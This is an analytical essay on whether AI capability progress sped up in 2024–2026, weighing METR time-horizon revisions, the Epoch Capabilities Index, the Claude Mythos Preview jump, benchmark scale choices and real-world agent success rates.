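On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well as the split. The researchers checked this by removing one model at a time or, for daily data, a tenth of the record at a time. They counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials among the best. They call this technique approximate, and it gives no confidence interval.

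A made-up index makes it easier to see why the record can't separate the curves. Suppose it rises 8 points a year for 21 months, jumps 3 points, and then rises 18 points a year. The quadratic y = 0.5 + 4t + 2.9t² passes very close to it:

| Years since the start | Jump and new slope | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 62.9 |
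| 5 | 75.5 | 93.0 |

The curve with a single event in 2024 and the curve that keeps accelerating are never more than about 2.4 points apart for the first three years. Ordinary scatter between models can be that large, so the data up to year three support both. Two years later, the curves differ by more than 17 points.

Even if the split is right, it doesn't show what caused the change. The label "reasoning model" covers three changes that arrived within months of one another: companies did much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began to write long chains of thought, and users and testers spent more compute on each answer. Nearly every earlier model lacks all three and nearly every later frontier model has all three, so a regression on release dates can't separate their effects. Experiments that vary one of them at a time, such as running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking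 on and off, provide better evidence.

Epoch AI adds that its three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. Much of the difference comes from which years and tasks METR used, so progress did not necessarily become twice as fast over those twenty months.

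The original paper already noted that progress might have been faster in 2024, with a doubling every three to five months. That hint rested on six data points, according to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times then depended on both the tasks and the starting year:

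| Period of the trend | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, growth is faster for later starting years, which is the evidence for acceleration. Comparing the columns shows that the new tasks alone account for a good part of the apparent speed-up since 2023. METR's estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models came out 877 days apart, so the old estimates imply a doubling every 188 days and the new ones a doubling every 148, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The intervals for the two post-2023 trends, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days, overlap a good deal.

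The figure for the whole period stayed at 196 days partly because METR couldn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and so reused their old estimates.

Time on this scale may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. On the new tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling roughly every 80 days. Most of that increase was within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it overstates the gain in ability. From then until Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled about every 110 days, which is slower but still nearly twice as fast as the seven-month trend. The flat range therefore doesn't account for all of the speed-up.

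The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for people who failed a task, for tasks with very few attempts, and for tasks where METR had only a guess. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the line on a logarithmic chart shifts up but keeps its slope, which determines the doubling time. An error that affects only long tasks would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one such case, in which METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people.

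The data are also thinnest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in March, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours with those tasks.

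METR therefore had to change the tasks again, and it published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

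That is roughly 110 days, which falls between January's figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. So the November result supports the faster trend of recent years, but it is poor evidence of a further speed-up during 2026. Comparing a working week with Opus 4.6's 12 hours doesn't give a growth rate either, because the horizon has grown more than sevenfold since February if its true value then was 5.3 hours, but has shrunk if it was 66 hours.

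The old seven-month trend now looks too slow. Cotra calculated in January that it would bring the horizon to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and gave a median forecast of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40, about a working week. The tasks have changed, so this is an imperfect test, but a model that could manage only 20-hour tasks would have needed luck to produce that result.

### Claude Mythos Preview

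The most discussed jump of 2026 came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which uses a different set of benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview scored about 161 two months later. Anthropic's earlier models had gained about 15.7 points a year, a rate at which the 8-point gain would have taken about six months.

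The larger claim, of more than eight months' progress in two, comes from a slope. Anthropic fitted a line with a bend and reported the result for different positions of the bend:

| Position of the bend | Before, points a year | After, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Two months at 4.28 times the old rate equals about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. But with the bend at Opus 4.6, the second slope depends almost entirely on one new model. That slope also implies a gain of 11 points in two months, more than the 8 on the chart, perhaps because the fitted line doesn't pass exactly through Opus 4.6.

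The choice of date matters just as much. A gain of eight points in two months is three times the old rate. Todd notes that one could allow another month for Mythos to be fully released, and eight points in three months is only twice the old rate. A company might delay or rush the release of a finished model by well over a month.

Outside estimates that converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's public scale put it roughly on trend. Todd first took this as a conflict between two indexes with different benchmarks. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, and that the conversion only placed Mythos beside models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the two results are compatible, because Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the industry's best on this measure and Mythos caught up. A trend line through Anthropic's models alone would show a jump, while a line through the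 record-holders from all companies would not. In 2024, nostalgebraist had found the same pattern in reverse for OpenAI.

Todd considers catching up, or luck, one of the two most plausible explanations. The other is an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a model about five times the size. Ho and colleagues estimated how much their capability measure rises with training compute in three families of Meta's Llama models. At those rates, five times the compute would add between 5 and 8 points on the public scale, so compute alone could account for most or all of the gain. This estimate is rough because the Llama models were much smaller and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute Mythos used. If a larger training run does explain the gain, Mythos brought forward some progress that would otherwise have come later, and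 the next models should have fallen back towards the earlier trend.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, scored in line with the earlier trend. But this is little evidence about the long run, because Opus was a smaller and cheaper line of models.

The time horizon couldn't settle the matter. Todd used the correlation between the two measures to predict that Mythos would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's suite took 30 hours. METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart in May, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. Todd suggested watching the 80% horizon instead, which he expected to be about 6 hours, short enough for METR to measure.

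METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 for this estimate, with March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

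This matches the smaller of Anthropic's two ratios, 1.86, and rules out the larger one as a lasting rate. If progress had run at 4.28 times the old rate from February to October, the average over the whole year would have been about 3.2 times, above the top of METR's interval. So Anthropic's later models stayed above the company's old trend, but they didn't keep improving at the rate seen between Opus 4.6 and Mythos. The change most likely happened in late 2025, before Mythos existed.

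It is unclear how far outsiders can rely on this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR attributes much of the speed-up to AI's help with research, which matters mainly for forecasts.

The public index shows no sign of a second acceleration across the industry. It rose 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or nearly 18 a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the leading score had reached 166 with GPT-6 Astra. If we date that to autumn 2026, the frontier gained 16 points in a little over a year, or about 14 a year. Scores differ between specialities by roughly as much as the frontier gains in a few months. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone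 and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

Two rates calculated from three models are weak evidence, but they are enough to make it doubtful that the frontier as a whole was moving twice as fast in 2026 as in 2025. Anthropic's rate of progress can double while the frontier's stays the same, at least until Anthropic has overtaken everyone else.

### Greenblatt's missing jump

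Greenblatt's search for a jump in August 2025 was better designed than most of the discussion of Mythos because he had specified the jump's size in advance as an eight-hour horizon. At the time, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at a little over two hours.

The later revision slightly weakens Greenblatt's result. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480 minutes, so the upper end reaches the eight hours he was looking for. The best estimate is still less than half of that, so he was probably right that no very large jump had occurred. But METR's data could firmly exclude only a jump much bigger than a doubling.

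His finding is consistent with Epoch AI's. The level jump in Epoch AI's analysis separates reasoning models from earlier ones, and by 2025 the leading models were already reasoning models. He was testing whether much more reinforcement learning would produce another jump. It seems to have produced steady growth at the new, faster rate, as OpenAI's results from o1 to o3 would also suggest.

### What so few models can reveal

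The two series contain less data than they appear to. *Time Horizon 1.1* has estimates for 14 models, only 11 of which set a record. METR's record before 2023 consists of three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Any three points lie fairly near some line, so the chart can't show whether progress was smooth between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

For a rough calculation, assume the horizon doubles every 131 days and each model independently lands above or below the trend by a typical factor of 1.4. With six evenly spaced models in one year, the 95% range for the estimated doubling time would be about 90 to 225 days. With twelve models over two years, it would be about 110 to 155 days. One year of data could therefore be too little to detect a substantial change in slope, but two years would usually be enough. The 2024 change took roughly two years to become convincing.

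Under these assumptions, a large level jump, such as a model four times above the trend, would stand out. But a method that moved the field ahead by two months would raise the horizon by a factor of only 1.4, no more than the ordinary scatter. A record made up of such small steps would look just like smooth growth.

Keeping only record-holders distorts the picture further. A model that scores above its true ability by chance may hold the record for months while other models improve enough to beat it. The chart then shows a plateau followed by a jump, even if capability grew steadily. Releasing more models also tends to raise the record without any of them being better. If scores vary randomly around the same true ability, the best of ten will on average be about one standard deviation higher than the best of two.

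Epoch AI's researchers repeated their tests with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not those models had set records. They also converted the series of records into daily values, once by carrying each record forward and once by drawing lines between records, so that months with many releases wouldn't count for more than months with few. Their main conclusions held each time.

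Neither check can correct for models that nobody measured. In May 2026 METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it says its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. If a missing model would have set the record, the next model METR measures appears to be a larger jump than it was.

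## How much does the answer depend on what is measured?

The claim that progress sped up in 2024 means that monthly gains became larger. Checking it requires a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements, just as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI capability has no such scale. Researchers can usually say which of two models is better, but whether a release was a jump depends partly on the scale they choose.

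Lewis points out that interpreting a test score takes two conversions, from the score to the ability tested and from that ability to the one people care about. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. Rough conversions are enough to rank people or models, but both conversions must be almost exact to measure the gaps between them.

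### The same five models on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year for five years. Each model completes every task up to a certain length and none that are longer, and the benchmark has many short tasks and few long ones.

| Model | Tasks completed | Log-odds of success | Time horizon | Doublings of the horizon since model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.0 | 10 minutes | 0 |
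| B | 67% | 0.7 | 20 minutes | 1.0 |
| C | 80% | 1.4 | 1 hour | 2.6 |
| D | 89% | 2.1 | 4 hours | 4.6 |
| E | 94% | 2.8 | 24 hours | 7.2 |

The same results show different trends on three scales, though all three rank the models in the same order. Progress in raw accuracy is slowing, with yearly gains of 17, 13, 9 and 5 points. Progress in log-odds is steady, because the ratio of successes to failures doubles every year. Progress in the logarithm of the time horizon is accelerating, because the horizon doubled once in the first year and 2.6 times in the last.

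The mix of tasks causes part of the disagreement. If a benchmark had equal numbers of tasks in each doubling of length, accuracy would rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon. METR's set of tasks comes close to this. Lewis found that every 6 percentage points of raw score on METR's tasks correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so METR's logarithmic chart looks much like a plain chart of tasks completed.

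The Epoch Capabilities Index also depends on a choice of scale. Its formula converts benchmark scores to capability with an S-shaped curve, but a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the data about as well. The choice makes little difference over several years. Even replacing each model's index score with its rank gives a series that correlates at about 0.97 with the original. But the choice can change the gap between two neighbouring releases, which is the gap people argue about when they call a release a jump.

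Time horizons give strange results as a measure of capability unless they are put on a logarithmic scale. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

### Does human time solve the problem?

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, agrees that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. If a model's FrontierMath score rises by 20 percentage points, the model has solved 60 more of the 300 problems. That could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems. But Lizka trusts measures that estimate a real quantity, such as an agent's profits or the human time a task requires.

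This is a good reply for practical purposes. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-hour job can use a two-hour horizon without believing it represents twice the capability of a one-hour horizon. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that measuring tasks by how long they take humans also lets researchers compare scores across different tests. No single ordinary test could usefully compare GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can write complex programs.

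The measured length of a task depends on who does it, though. On tasks from maintaining METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it had hired to set baseline times. A task that took the hired people two hours therefore took the engineers about 12 minutes. If the ratio were the same for all tasks, using the engineers' times would change the horizons but not their doubling time.

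Lewis's deeper objection is that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. An adult might recall 7 × 8 a few times faster than a child can work it out, but need weeks of study to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an hour. If so, steady gains in a model's ability would produce exponential growth in its horizon, and the exponential would reflect how long people take rather than how fast AI is progressing.

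Human time doesn't convert neatly into useful work either. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of programmers first found that AI made them about 20% slower, then found a possible speedup of about 20%, with many caveats. Lewis considers money the least bad measure, because willingness to pay shows what an improvement is worth to someone. But money can be a poor guide to future capability. One commenter noted that if Anthropic's revenue stayed on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

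### Could the tests have caused the 2024 speed-up?

Stretching a scale smoothly can turn steady progress into gradual acceleration, but it can't create a sharp bend. For a bend to be an artefact, the scale has to change at that point, and Lewis suggests that it did.

Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. They also separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. In the index's formula, their scores rise about 1.5 times as steeply with capability as those of older benchmarks. METR's original tasks similarly combine a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks. Success on the longer tasks rises more steeply with capability because they have many steps. The speed-up in METR's data begins when models complete about 25% of the tasks, close to where the short set ends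 and the longer one begins. Both series may therefore have sped up because the tests changed.

Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the index may have adjusted correctly for the steeper benchmarks. The records of individual companies also provide evidence against a fault in the scale. Such a fault should bend every company's line at the same score, whenever its models reach it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, about where the industry's line bends. But Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, when its models scored roughly 20 points higher. The change in tests may have exaggerated the 2024 speed-up in the index, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

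### Crashing waves and rising tides

Whether people experience progress as sudden also depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech measured this decline for ordinary office and professional work.

The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks and kept those on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in no more than 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the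 answer without edits. The final data covered 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and more than 60,000 ratings.

Across all models, 60% of answers were good enough to use, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. To relate success to task length, Mertens's team fitted this curve:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β log₁₀ T

P is the chance that a manager would accept the answer, T is the time a person would need, and α and β are constants. They found β = −0.27, so making a task ten times longer would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. When they fitted the same curve to METR's data, they found β = −1.08, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

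The table below shows why the slope matters. It tracks models' success rate, starting at 10%, on a group of tasks of the same length. The time horizon doubles every four months in every column, but the last column uses an invented, much steeper slope.

| Time | MIT slope (−0.27) | METR slope (−1.08) | Very steep slope (−4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 year | 12% | 23% | 80% |
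| 2 years | 15% | 44% | 99% |
| 3 years | 19% | 67% | nearly 100% |

On the very steep curve, models go from usually failing to usually succeeding within a year. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave, because the jump happens in one group of tasks after another. On a shallow curve, success rises slowly on tasks of all lengths at once, like a tide. Mertens and colleagues describe METR's results as closer to a wave, but at METR's slope, models would still take several years to go from usually failing to usually succeeding.

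In the MIT study, the best models' success rate on tasks of about 1.5 hours rose from about 60% to 70% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, so progress would look different plotted against model size than against time. If the trend over time continued, models would reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most such tasks by 2030, which the team treats as an upper bound.

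The same data can make progress look fast or slow. The time horizon, the length of task that models could complete at a given success rate, doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. But the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Success rates fell only slowly as tasks got longer, so a small rise in success lengthened the horizon a lot. Over those 15 months, the fitted curve implies that the horizon at 60% success went from 1.5 hours to roughly 65 hours, while the horizon at 80% success never exceeded about five minutes. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report changes in success rates, which seems sensible whenever success depends so weakly on task length.

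### Why METR's curve is steeper

Mertens's team ruled out several explanations for the difference. METR's tasks include some that take only seconds, but leaving out the shortest still gave a slope of −0.99. Errors in workers' estimates of task length would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Combining many models could hide steep individual curves, but fitting each model separately still gave slopes much shallower than METR's.

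They think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, where one mistake can ruin the result. A memo or lesson plan can have many acceptable versions, and a manager may forgive a weak paragraph. But the slope for computing and mathematical occupations was −0.29, barely steeper than the average, so subject matter alone doesn't explain the gap.

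The study's format probably explains part of it. Even a task that would take a person several days came with all its information in a short prompt and needed only a short written answer. The models did not have to search files, test their work or keep track of a project over hundreds of steps, and these may be the main reasons long tasks are hard. The team acknowledges that its design excludes such work.

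Raters' mistakes could also flatten the curve. If the true success rate fell from 90% on short tasks to 30% on long ones, and raters accepted 80% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, the measured rate would fall only from 76% to 52%. Mertens and colleagues doubt that noise in the ratings biased their estimates much, and they excluded about 43% of their initial data because of poor quality. But attention checks can't show whether an experienced worker would spot a subtle error in a plan that nobody has carried out. The study is therefore good evidence of gradual progress on self-contained writing and advice, but weaker evidence about long projects.

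### Full benchmarks and early stopping

Benchmark scores also become misleading as models approach the maximum. Halving the error rate from 40% to 20% adds 20 points, while halving it from 4% to 2% adds only 2, so progress seems to stall. Researchers then switch to a harder test, on which the same models score low and the next ones improve quickly. A reader who follows one test at a time sees leaps and plateaus, even if the models improve steadily.

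Linking old and new tests can remove these false steps, but the result depends on which tests researchers add, as METR's change of tasks in January 2026 showed. Lizka suspects that people tend to design benchmarks that separate the models available at the time. This would put extra questions wherever models cluster and so stretch that part of the scale. Combining more benchmarks would not necessarily help, because 20 benchmarks with the same bias might give only about as much information as three independent ones.

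Researchers' incentives can hide real steps. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, gives an example from ImageNet, a test of whether programs can label photographs. Batch normalisation, a method that keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, was a large advance, and later networks would have performed much worse without it. Yet when it was introduced, the record error rate fell only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their system once they beat the record.

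If researchers often do this, a record can look smooth even when the methods behind it vary greatly in importance. Greenblatt notes that it wouldn't happen when beating the record by a wide margin is easy, as it seems to have been with residual networks, another major advance in image recognition. A commenter replied that many people will also compete over small improvements to more advanced AI, so the same incentives should keep its progress smooth. That is plausible while the competition continues, but a company working alone on a method could still produce a jump.

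Companies can also smooth the record by choosing what to release. If a company has a model far ahead of its last one, it can release it immediately or release several intermediate versions first. The intermediate versions turn what would have been a jump on the chart into a slope, even though the final capability and date may be the same.

### Benchmark horizons and horizons at work

Most benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check. In November 2026 METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, though two of them had the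 highest scores on its capability index.

OpenAI has published data on how coding agents perform in its researchers' daily work. It described its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

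| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A curve like METR's through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's November figure for the leading models was about a working week, roughly 18 times as long. The OpenAI curve is also steep, with a slope of about −1.5 on the scale Mertens's team used. Two broad bands can't determine a slope precisely, but they suggest that the shallow curve in the MIT study is not a general feature of real work.

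The gap looks much wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted capability-index scores into METR-style horizons and got 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam estimated horizons of only about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's, so the converted figure is 133 times as long as the first and 177 times as long as the second. The Google estimate is based on the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

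The gap is real, but 133-fold is probably too high. Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. The 80% horizon is about a fourteenth of the 50% horizon in Todd's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and about a seventh in his forecast for Mythos Preview. If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour week, those ratios give an 80% horizon of about 3 to 6 hours, or 15 to 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also found smaller gaps when he compared the companies' models with benchmark estimates for the same models, at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

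Some of the remaining gap comes from differences in what counts as a task and what counts as success. Benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks, but people at work sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80%, however short the tasks were. Naam lists this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, is far ahead.

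Human help also makes a large difference. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The company also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. That claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks without intervention, because the amount of supervision differs.

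An agent's success rate depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs models for users. The mix of work also changes as people learn what agents can do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If people also give agents harder tasks of similar length, workplace success rates will understate how much the agents have improved.

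OpenAI's figures still show rapid growth in the 50% horizon but very little in the 80% horizon. Fitting the same curve to the March data gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so that horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. The fitted 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The 80% figures are rough because they lie far outside the two time bands, but Naam also found slow growth at 80% between June and October. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much more likely to finish long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

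## Do the improvements multiply one another?

People who describe progress as compounding often assume that larger models, written reasoning, reasoning training and scaffolds multiply one another's benefits. To check this for two methods, researchers must measure a model with neither method, with each one alone, and with both. If the second method brings the same proportional gain with or without the first, the gains multiply. If its proportional gain is smaller when the first is present, the two partly substitute for each other. If it is larger, each makes the other more useful. Researchers also need to repeat the measurements at several model sizes, because size is one of the supposed steps.

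Whether improvements multiply one another depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model solves 10% of tasks, either of two methods alone raises this to 20%, and both together raise it to 36%. In percentage points, the second method adds 10 on its own and 16 on top of the first, so the two seem to reinforce each other. As a ratio, the second method doubles the success rate on its own but multiplies it by only 1.8 on top of the first, so the two look like partial substitutes. In odds, the second method multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 in both cases, so the gains multiply exactly.

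On METR's curve, multiplying the odds of success by a constant also multiplies the time horizon by a constant, as long as the slope stays the same. Gains that add in log-odds therefore multiply the horizon. This is Lewis's objection about scales in another form. The flat range that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes distorts the comparison further, because a method gets more credit if developers add it while their model's horizon is in that range.

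### Evidence from pairs of methods

Some interactions appear on any scale used to measure performance, because the second method helps in one case and does nothing, or does harm, in the other. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered the scores of small models but tripled the score of the largest PaLM model. In Qu's experiment, reinforcement learning helped a small Qwen model only after the model had seen some examples that combined two operations. Changing the scaffold can also reverse the ranking of two models.

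It is less clear whether such gains keep growing. After 100 combined examples, Qu's model gained 39 points on its first attempts, and its odds of success rose 13-fold. After 300, the gain was smaller in points (24) but larger in odds (33-fold).

Other pairs are substitutes. Training models to reason made it almost redundant to ask them to think step by step. The parts of a modern transformer also overlap. Gundlach's team found that the combined gain was little more than a third of the product of the separate gains.

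Many comparisons lack one of the four measurements needed to test whether two improvements interact. When Epoch AI divided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain between training and longer thinking, it could not measure the effect of longer thinking without the training, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no extended thinking mode. The split doesn't test whether the methods interact, because the gains from two successive changes always multiply to give the total gain.

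### How small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks

There is a simple reason why improvements might multiply on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the arithmetic behind sudden jumps in scores to the length of tasks. If errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to undo, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step. To find the length at which the model succeeds half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms. This gives n ln p = ln 0.5, so:

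n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy from 80% to 90% roughly doubles the task length n, while the much smaller gain from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. When errors are rare, n is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles n. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while accuracy on short tests barely changes, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

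The formula also shows how two methods can substitute, multiply or do better than multiply. Suppose a model gets 2% of steps wrong, so that it manages 34 steps at 50% success. Either of two methods alone cuts the error rate to 1.1%, which raises the length to 63 steps. The result of using both depends on which errors they remove:

| What the methods do | Error rate with both | Length with both |
|---|---|---|
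| Remove the same errors | 1.1% | 63 steps |
| Each cut the remaining errors by 45% | 0.6% | 114 steps |
| Remove different errors | 0.2% | 346 steps |

Testing each method alone would give the same results in all three cases. In the last case, both methods remove the same number of errors, but the first multiplies the length of tasks a model can complete by 1.8 and the second multiplies it by 5.5. A developer who fixes faults one by one could therefore see task length grow by a larger factor each time, even if no fix removes more errors than the one before.

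Sinha and colleagues tested execution with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many common five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first step, yet the larger ones kept the right total for many more turns. The researchers saw no sign that the benefit of size was diminishing, though they tested at most four sizes in each family.

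They then measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, models from 27 billion to about a trillion parameters handled six at most, so size made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle four, while R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, handled over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432. If errors were independent, the last two results would imply error rates of about 0.01% and 0.05% per step, a difference that a short test would not detect.

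A task's total length is the number of turns multiplied by the steps in each turn. Larger models managed more turns, and reasoning allowed more steps per turn. Multiplying these separately measured gains doesn't give the combined length, because the number of turns a model can manage changes with the number of steps in each. The frontier reasoning models differ in training as well as size, so we can't tell from their scores how much size alone adds once a model can reason.

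### Are errors independent?

In the running-total task, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was close to perfect on the first step, but its accuracy on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy on each step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

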